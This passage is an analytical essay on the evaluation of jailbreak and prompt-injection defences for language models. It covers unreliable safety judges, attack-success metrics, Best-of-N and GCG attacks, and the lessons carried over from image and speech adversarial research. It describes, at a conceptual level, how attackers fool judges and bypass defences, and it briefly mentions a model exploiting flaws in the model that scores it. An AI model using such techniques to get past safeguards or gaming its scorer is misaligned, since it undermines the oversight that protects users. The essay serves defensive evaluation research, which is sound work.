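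Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing to comply. To separate the two effects, they tried 37 jailbreaks on a model that was already willing to comply because its developers had removed its safety training. They also asked GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. Two attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request were exceptions to this correlation and kept the quality of the answers fairly high.

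### How good the judges are now

StrongREJECT's designers tested their own judge, so an outside comparison is useful. Mu ran six judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. Five of the six judges need a general language model, and Mu gave them all the same one. On the first set of 400 replies, a newer judge called JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. (JADES's developers had also assembled that set, but JADES came first on the other set too.)

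Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a judge. People labelled 73 of the 330 replies in the second set as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 replies, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 successes. The measured success rate would be 26%, close to the true rate of 22%, because the 18 misses offset most of the 30 false alarms.

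The judge's errors no longer cancel out when an attack keeps trying until the judge flags a reply. Best-of-N, a simple jailbreak, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply as harmful. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000. The judge would then flag about ten of 10,000 replies, so the attack would almost certainly count as a success.

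*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under several attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four well-known judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Using several judges together did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

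The near-chance accuracy comes from a test in which people labelled only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the replies that the other judges were also most likely to get wrong. Mu's figures are probably closer to a judge's accuracy on an ordinary mix of replies. But a judge that does well on an ordinary mix may still be nearly useless on the replies that an extensive search picks out, and those replies determine the success rate of an attack like Best-of-N.

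The same selection affects another result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, that flagged replies did not become more harmful as an attack's optimisation continued. Further optimisation might still have increased the number of harmful replies. The paper also counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, whereas StrongREJECT measures how useful the reply is. A confident but useless answer can therefore count as a success under the first rule and close to a failure under the second.

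Judges can also miss harmful replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the output could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A defence that changes how a model writes could therefore make it appear safer even if its replies are just as harmful. The researchers also got some judges to pass every harmful reply by deliberately altering the replies. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to such manipulation depends heavily on the wording of its instructions and the model behind it.

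A third fault is that the scoring favours defences that resemble the judge. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence runs the judge on every answer and blocks whatever it flags. If the judge misses 15% of harmful answers, the defence lets those through, the judge misses them again when scoring, and the measured attack success rate is zero. A defence that used a related classifier, trained on similar data, would produce a weaker version of the same effect.

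When Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, they checked their successful attacks by hand for a similar reason. This kind of check removes false alarms, so it can only lower the success rate an attacker claims. It doesn't find harmful answers that the judge missed, so a defender would have to check the attacks scored as failures.

### Attempts and behaviours

Suppose two papers test the same model on the same 100 harmful behaviours, with ten attempts at each, and use a perfect judge. The first divides successful attempts by all attempts and reports 5%. The second counts a behaviour as jailbroken if any of its ten attempts worked, so its figure depends on how the successes are spread across the behaviours.

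| How the successes are spread | Share of attempts | Share of behaviours, expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 behaviours always work, 95 never do | 5% | 5% |
| 50 behaviours work 10% of the time, 50 never do | 5% | 33% |
| All 100 behaviours work 5% of the time | 5% | 40% |

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. One paper might therefore report 5% and another 40% for the same attack, and a reader might conclude that the second paper's attack was much stronger. Converting one rate into the other requires the results for each behaviour, which papers often leave out.

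Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack got far more tries than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported that their attack, which only varies the settings for choosing each next token, succeeded on 89% of requests with Llama 2, compared with 31% for GCG. For each request, their attack drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a second model picked the most promising, while GCG got one reply. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

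The comparison therefore does not show which attack is better. A fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its own search worked. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, a single reply's chance of success stayed at about 20% under most settings. More random settings helped mainly by raising the chance for many requests from almost zero to a small value, which over 49 tries became a large chance of at least one success.

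They also sent the 160 requests from the comparison of 17 jailbreaks to a small Llama 2 model, unaltered, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The judges were not identical, and the requests include harmless questions about adult websites, so the 83% is weak evidence of danger. Even so, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat sending the unaltered request 50 times.

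Counting the same thing is still not enough if the judge errs differently on different models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Take two models with a true rate of 50%. On the first, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports 46% for the first model and 60% for the second.

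Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a language model judge.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems, including small test sets, which also make comparisons less precise. At 90% confidence, the margin of error is up to about 5 percentage points either way with StrongREJECT's 313 requests, and up to about 8 with 100 requests, a common number.

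### Models that change during the test

Anyone who kept a copy of the 2018 version of DeepSpeech can still attack it. Closed language models, by contrast, are often updated without notice. Rando and colleagues note that developers may add a filter or extra training against a particular attack soon after someone publishes it. This protects users but makes the published result impossible to repeat. After the GCG paper, for instance, some closed models began to resist its suffixes. Schwinn and colleagues write that outsiders cannot tell whether those models became more robust or merely harder to test.

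If the judge is a closed model too, it can change between two papers that name it as their common standard. Even a judge that stays the same may give inconsistent scores. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of red-teaming practitioners, one complained that StrongREJECT's score for the same prompt could vary. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes closed models, partly because they change and partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended.

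Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models for a guaranteed period. They also want some research to return to goals that a program can check. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden input. The tester then knows that a solution exists and can check whether the attack has found it, as in the brute-force test cases that Carlini's team built for GPT-2 in 2023. This would restore much of what made speech attacks easy to test.

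The proposal would also leave a lot out, as they acknowledge. People have jailbroken most leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had not found, and testing a model that guards a key would not have exposed that weakness. The proposal is better suited to comparing search algorithms than to deciding whether a chatbot is safe.

### What helps the defender

Some of the differences favour the defence. One second of speech gives an attacker 16,000 numbers to adjust, while a 20-token suffix gives 20 choices from a vocabulary of about 32,000. With fewer values to change, there may be fewer attacks to find. The advantage is modest because the attacker can write a longer prompt, and models that accept images or sound also give the attacker many more numbers to adjust.

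Defenders can make more use of meaning with language models than with image classifiers. A detector for altered images had to look for a faint disturbance, and such detectors mostly failed. A filter on a language model can read the request and the answer, and Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for such filters. Rando and colleagues discuss a related argument that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than errors on images. An image classifier must label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way, whereas a chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb in any context. They are not convinced, because an attacker can split a harmful question into innocent ones.

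A company can also monitor its users and close attackers' accounts. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, but less than a 10% chance if the company closes the account after ten. The success rate per attempt may therefore be more relevant for a monitored service, and the rate over many attempts may be more relevant for a model that anyone can download. However, attackers can open new accounts, and suspensions also stop honest testers. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of filters and secrecy have protected users, but warn that they also prevent outsiders from testing the system properly.

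### Which older lessons still apply

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language model defences is more like ordinary computer security than like research on adversarial examples, which had clear definitions and a strong standard attack.

Several practices from image and speech research depend on conditions that don't hold for jailbreaks. These include plotting attack success against distortion, relying on one standard attack algorithm, and checking that an attack with no limit on distortion succeeds.

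The advice to assume that the attacker knows the defence still applies to jailbreaks, and it matters more when no standard attack is available to reveal a tester's mistakes. Testers can also still check an attack by trying it first on a model known to be weak, and by giving the attack more computation to see whether the result changes. Scoring needs a new check, in which people review a sample of the judge's decisions for each model and each attack, including the replies it called harmless.

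The difficulty of searching for and scoring jailbreaks only partly explains why defences were tested so weakly. Most of the defences that Nasr's team re-tested were meant to stop prompt injections, and a program can usually check whether those succeed, so vague definitions of harm are no excuse for testing these defences weakly. Most of the re-tested defences also took little computation to break, so the difficulty of the search can't be the full explanation either.

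## How separate research communities and incentives contributed

The difficulty of testing explains only part of the gap. The rest may depend on whom the researchers learned from and what they stood to gain or lose from a hard test. Their publications are on record, but their reasons mostly are not, because no study seems to have asked the designers of jailbreak defences what they had read.

### Safety and security research

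*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two fields that developed separately. Safety researchers mostly studied accidents, meaning unintended harm from a system, while security researchers studied attackers, so the two fields measured risk differently. A large sample can reveal how often accidents happen, because their rate tends to be stable, but it can miss the rare failures that an attacker looks for.

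Funding reinforced the split. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that research under another programme. In 2021 a workshop at ICLR called on the safety and security communities to work together. By then, some safety researchers had already begun to treat security problems as part of their own field.

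The two fields also saw jailbreaks differently. Critics dismissed them because the models' bomb-making instructions were too naive to help anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security point of view, a refusal that an attacker can bypass is a failure regardless of how useful the answer is, and that the same failure will matter more in a more capable model.

The separation between the research communities is well documented, but its effect on testing is conjecture. Someone used to estimating accident rates might well regard a few hundred harmful prompts as a fair sample, but nobody has shown that designers with a safety background tested their defences less well than others did.

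Publication venues only partly support the explanation that separate research communities kept lessons from carrying over. Most of the main speech attacks appeared at security conferences, including the hidden voice commands of 2016, DolphinAttack, CommanderSong and the work on psychoacoustic hiding. The 2019 triggers for GPT-2 appeared at a language processing conference, and circuit breakers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. But the image defences that Athalye's and Tramèr's teams broke had also come from machine learning conferences. Separate venues may explain why few jailbreak researchers knew the speech work, but they are a poor explanation for missing the same lessons from image research, which machine learning conferences had published.

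### What citation studies can and cannot show

No study seems to have measured how often safety and security researchers cite or work with each other. The nearest ones compare safety with AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 4,564 people who had written more than one paper, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. It counted co-authors because a citation is an unreliable sign that someone has absorbed the cited work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classified 95.4% of papers as disengaged from the other field. The separation between safety and ethics is only weak evidence about how much safety researchers engage with security research.

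*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the terms in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers and found that adversarial attacks and defences formed one of the four main clusters. This suggests that safety researchers did not ignore such work, although the answer depends partly on who counts as a safety researcher.

A simpler explanation is that many of the researchers were new. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from roughly 35 papers to roughly 1,300. A field that grows this fast must recruit many people who missed the earlier arguments, regardless of any division between research communities. Silva's count cannot test this explanation because it doesn't track researchers' careers. It also includes no security conferences and puts the robustness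 of narrow models in a separate category from safety, so a jailbreak defence would probably count as safety research but a defence for a speech recogniser would not.

The earlier work that papers describe is more direct evidence, though two papers are a tiny sample. The short history of testing in Nasr and colleagues' 2025 paper discusses image attacks and cites no attack on speech. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces prompt injection back to old payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line as the voice, so callers could get free calls by making that tone with a toy whistle. Its background section also covers SQL injection and similar attacks on websites, but does not mention hidden voice commands, the closest precedent involving a machine learning model.

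Two papers are too few to support a general claim. A missing citation is also weak evidence that researchers didn't know about earlier work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the first paper, David Wagner co-wrote the second, and both had worked on hidden voice commands.

### A small literature on speech defences

Researchers had done little work on defending speech recognition systems, so there was little to forget. The speech detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 was the only non-image defence they had seen at the three main machine learning conferences.

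Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited by 16 surveys into attacks and defences. The Florida group's survey of attacks on speech recognisers cites 39 attack papers and 20 defence papers, but it found only one published defence against altered recordings. The other defence papers presumably dealt with different attacks or with images.

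In 2023, researchers could find only a handful of papers on failed speech defences, and the small size of that literature is documented. They could also have read about dozens of failed image defences and used the 2019 checklist for testing. It is therefore more surprising that so many people neglected the image work than that they neglected the speech work.

### Doubts about adversarial examples

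Early critics of research on tiny changes to pictures included some of the people who did it, such as Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to found the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) wrote that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They also questioned why a slightly altered picture should be a different security problem from any other input an attacker might make, which would include a jailbreak.

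Some safety researchers were harsher. They recalled conference halls full of posters about small changes to images, nearly all presented as helping with AI safety, and thought nearly all of those claims were wrong. They mainly objected to adversarial training as a route to aligned AI, because it removes only the errors that researchers can find. Training against one type of change often gives little protection against another, and it takes a lot of computation.

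FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that later built the jailbreak leaderboard, argued in 2023 that safety researchers should not ignore the problem. Many plans for aligning a powerful model rely on a second model to score its answers or check its behaviour. Training pushes the main model towards whatever scores well, so it can find and exploit a flaw in the second model even without an outside attacker. FAR.AI also doubted that greater ability would remove such flaws. Its researchers had trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

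FAR.AI and its critics disagreed less than this suggests. FAR.AI also thought the usual work on small changes was crowded and slow, and it preferred systems designed to stay safe when one of their models failed. They mainly disagreed about whether the weakness would matter for advanced AI, and jailbreaks have since supported FAR.AI's view that it would. The critics were right about adversarial training, at least for R2D2, which learned to resist one jailbreak but failed against another style of prompt.

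None of these objections applied to the methods for testing a defence, which are useful whether the attacker changes a pixel or writes a page of text. People who thought the topic irrelevant may never have read the papers on testing. This is conjecture, although their low opinion of the topic is documented.

### Redwood Research revises its claims

One safety group, the nonprofit Redwood Research, did take up adversarial training, and then publicly corrected its account of the results. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to filter the output of a model that continued short stories. The filter had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. They chose this task as a small-scale version of preventing a catastrophe, where even a single failure is unacceptable.

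Before adversarial training, the filter, set to a cautious threshold, missed an injury in only about 0.003% of ordinary continuations. Finding one failure by random sampling would have required reading about 30,000 continuations, at a cost of about $10,000. Paid attackers using a tool that suggested word changes needed 13 minutes and about $8 to find one. After the team trained the filter on several thousand such attacks, the time rose to 26 minutes, and the failure rate on ordinary text hardly changed.

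The first announcement presented this as progress towards highly reliable systems, but a reader soon objected that doubling the attacker's time was a small gain. In September 2022, four months after the paper, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone had been too positive. The team had kept attacking its own filter, and in about 40 minutes one member built a plainly violent example that the filter gave only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

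The team had also found that, at an ordinary threshold, the filter classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although people had labelled 79% of similar examples in the training set as injurious. The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise features specific to that attack. Small models and poor training choices could also explain the result, so the team did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work.

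Outside critics later said that the team should have read more earlier research or consulted specialists first. A defender of the project replied that the approach was still underexplored, although perhaps a hundred earlier papers had tried something like it. The critics granted that more reading beforehand might lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily. Either way, Redwood avoided the mistake that later became common. Its attackers worked against the actual filter, and the team reported the attackers' effort in minutes. The team misjudged how much a factor of two mattered, but corrected this without waiting for another team to break the filter. This is only one case, but it does not fit the idea that safety researchers were especially careless about testing.

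### A warning to alignment researchers

In 2024, Carlini gave alignment researchers a talk on the lessons of image research, called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room, and presented his own field's history as a cautionary tale. He said researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. The best defences for small colour photographs had improved steadily until about 2020 and then levelled off.

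Carlini showed how bad the tests could still be, using a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The classifier labelled about 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%, and the designers should have realised from this that the attack was pushing the wrong way. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. A security conference had accepted this paper, so a lack of contact with security research cannot explain every weak test.

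Carlini advised the audience to choose their problems carefully. He told them that if a plan for safe AI depends on someone first solving adversarial examples, "you're going to lose". He later helped design CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that is in line with this advice because it limits what planted text can make an agent do.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker fewer choices. Carlini agreed that it might be, but doubted that anyone could tell. He said he could judge an image defence in two days, but did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, developed this argument in their 2025 paper.

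All the talk's examples of failed defences came from images, not speech. *StruQ* and circuit breakers were public before the talk, so it could not have influenced their tests. But Schwinn and colleagues had published much the same warning in October 2023, and some of the defences that failed in the 2025 re-test came out after both the talk and that warning, when the advice was easy to find.

### What a designer gains from an easy test

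A fixed set of prompts takes little effort to run and scores every defence on the same scale. An adaptive test takes skilled work for each defence, and its results are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so they warn readers not to rank the defences by their results. A designer who needs a table showing that a new defence beats five older ones has a good reason to use fixed prompts, but the scores in that table don't measure security.

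Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, which suggests that people rarely take part in the tests. The figure does not show how many of the tests are weak, because automated metrics can also score adaptive attacks.

Zhang argues that publishing rewards attacks more than defences. An attack paper has to show only one failure, whereas a defence paper makes a claim about every attack. In Zhang's sample, security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers. AI venues were nearly even, with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers, although NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML each had slightly more defences than attacks. Zhang counted only papers that surveys had cited, so the figures partly reflect the surveys' topics. One survey on jailbreak guardrails cites 58 defence papers and 35 attack papers.

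Zhang may be right that defences must meet a standard few can reach, even though re-tests repeatedly found that published defences had been tested weakly. A thorough test is likely to break the defence and leave its designer with nothing to publish, and a reviewer with a few hours cannot easily tell a strong attack from a weak one. The designer's safest course is therefore to run a test that looks thorough but finds no weakness. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has documented designers reasoning this way, and many probably believed their own results.

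Attack papers did not always help either. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Javier Rando complained that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet, the image benchmark on which teams used to compete for small gains in accuracy. Many papers raised the success rate a few points by exploiting a well-known weakness. Rando noted that people who tested defences, meanwhile, still used the original GCG attack instead of its improved successors.

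Rando wanted researchers to attack systems claimed to be robust, which would have produced more re-tests. Some colleagues defended the small improvements because they bring new people into the field. They may, but competing on a fixed benchmark does not teach newcomers how to test a defence.

### The people who worked on both

Several researchers who learned these lessons on speech recognition are also prominent in the later work on language models, which suggests the lessons were not simply lost between generations. Carlini worked on hidden voice commands and later on the tests of jailbreak defences. Lea Schönherr, who led the work on psychoacoustic hiding, has since studied the security of language models. Her co-author Thorsten Holz also helped write the 2023 prompt injection paper by Greshake and colleagues.

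Bo Li, Pin-Yu Chen and Dawn Song all worked on the speech detector that Tramèr's team broke. They also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Qi, in which they ask safety researchers to take attackers seriously and describe security as the ability to withstand adaptive adversaries.

Wagner's case is the most informative because he went on to build defences. *StruQ* puts the developer's instructions and outside text in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the first. Its designers assumed an attacker who knew the prompt and its format, and they tried at least 15 types of attack. Attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without the defence, and *StruQ* describes itself as "not yet fully secure". Nasr's team broke it in every case they tried, confirming a weakness its designers had already reported.

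The tests of its successor could more easily give a false impression. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), again including Wagner, used fixed attacks and GCG, which they call adaptive. The label is partly justified, because the defence lies in the model's weights and an attack that computes gradients on the defended model therefore takes it into account. But GCG is a weak search, and the fixed attacks were weaker still.

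On AgentDojo, the fixed attacks succeeded only 14.7% of the time even on the undefended model. On a web-browsing benchmark, the defence cut the success rate for complete attacks from 2.4% to 0%, but a rate that low left it almost nothing to improve. Nasr's team later reached 96% on AgentDojo against the defended model. Wagner had spent years breaking other people's defences, so ignorance of the earlier work cannot explain the choice of tests. More likely, the team had no strong ready-made attack on text, and building one to use against a defence they had just finished would have taken work.
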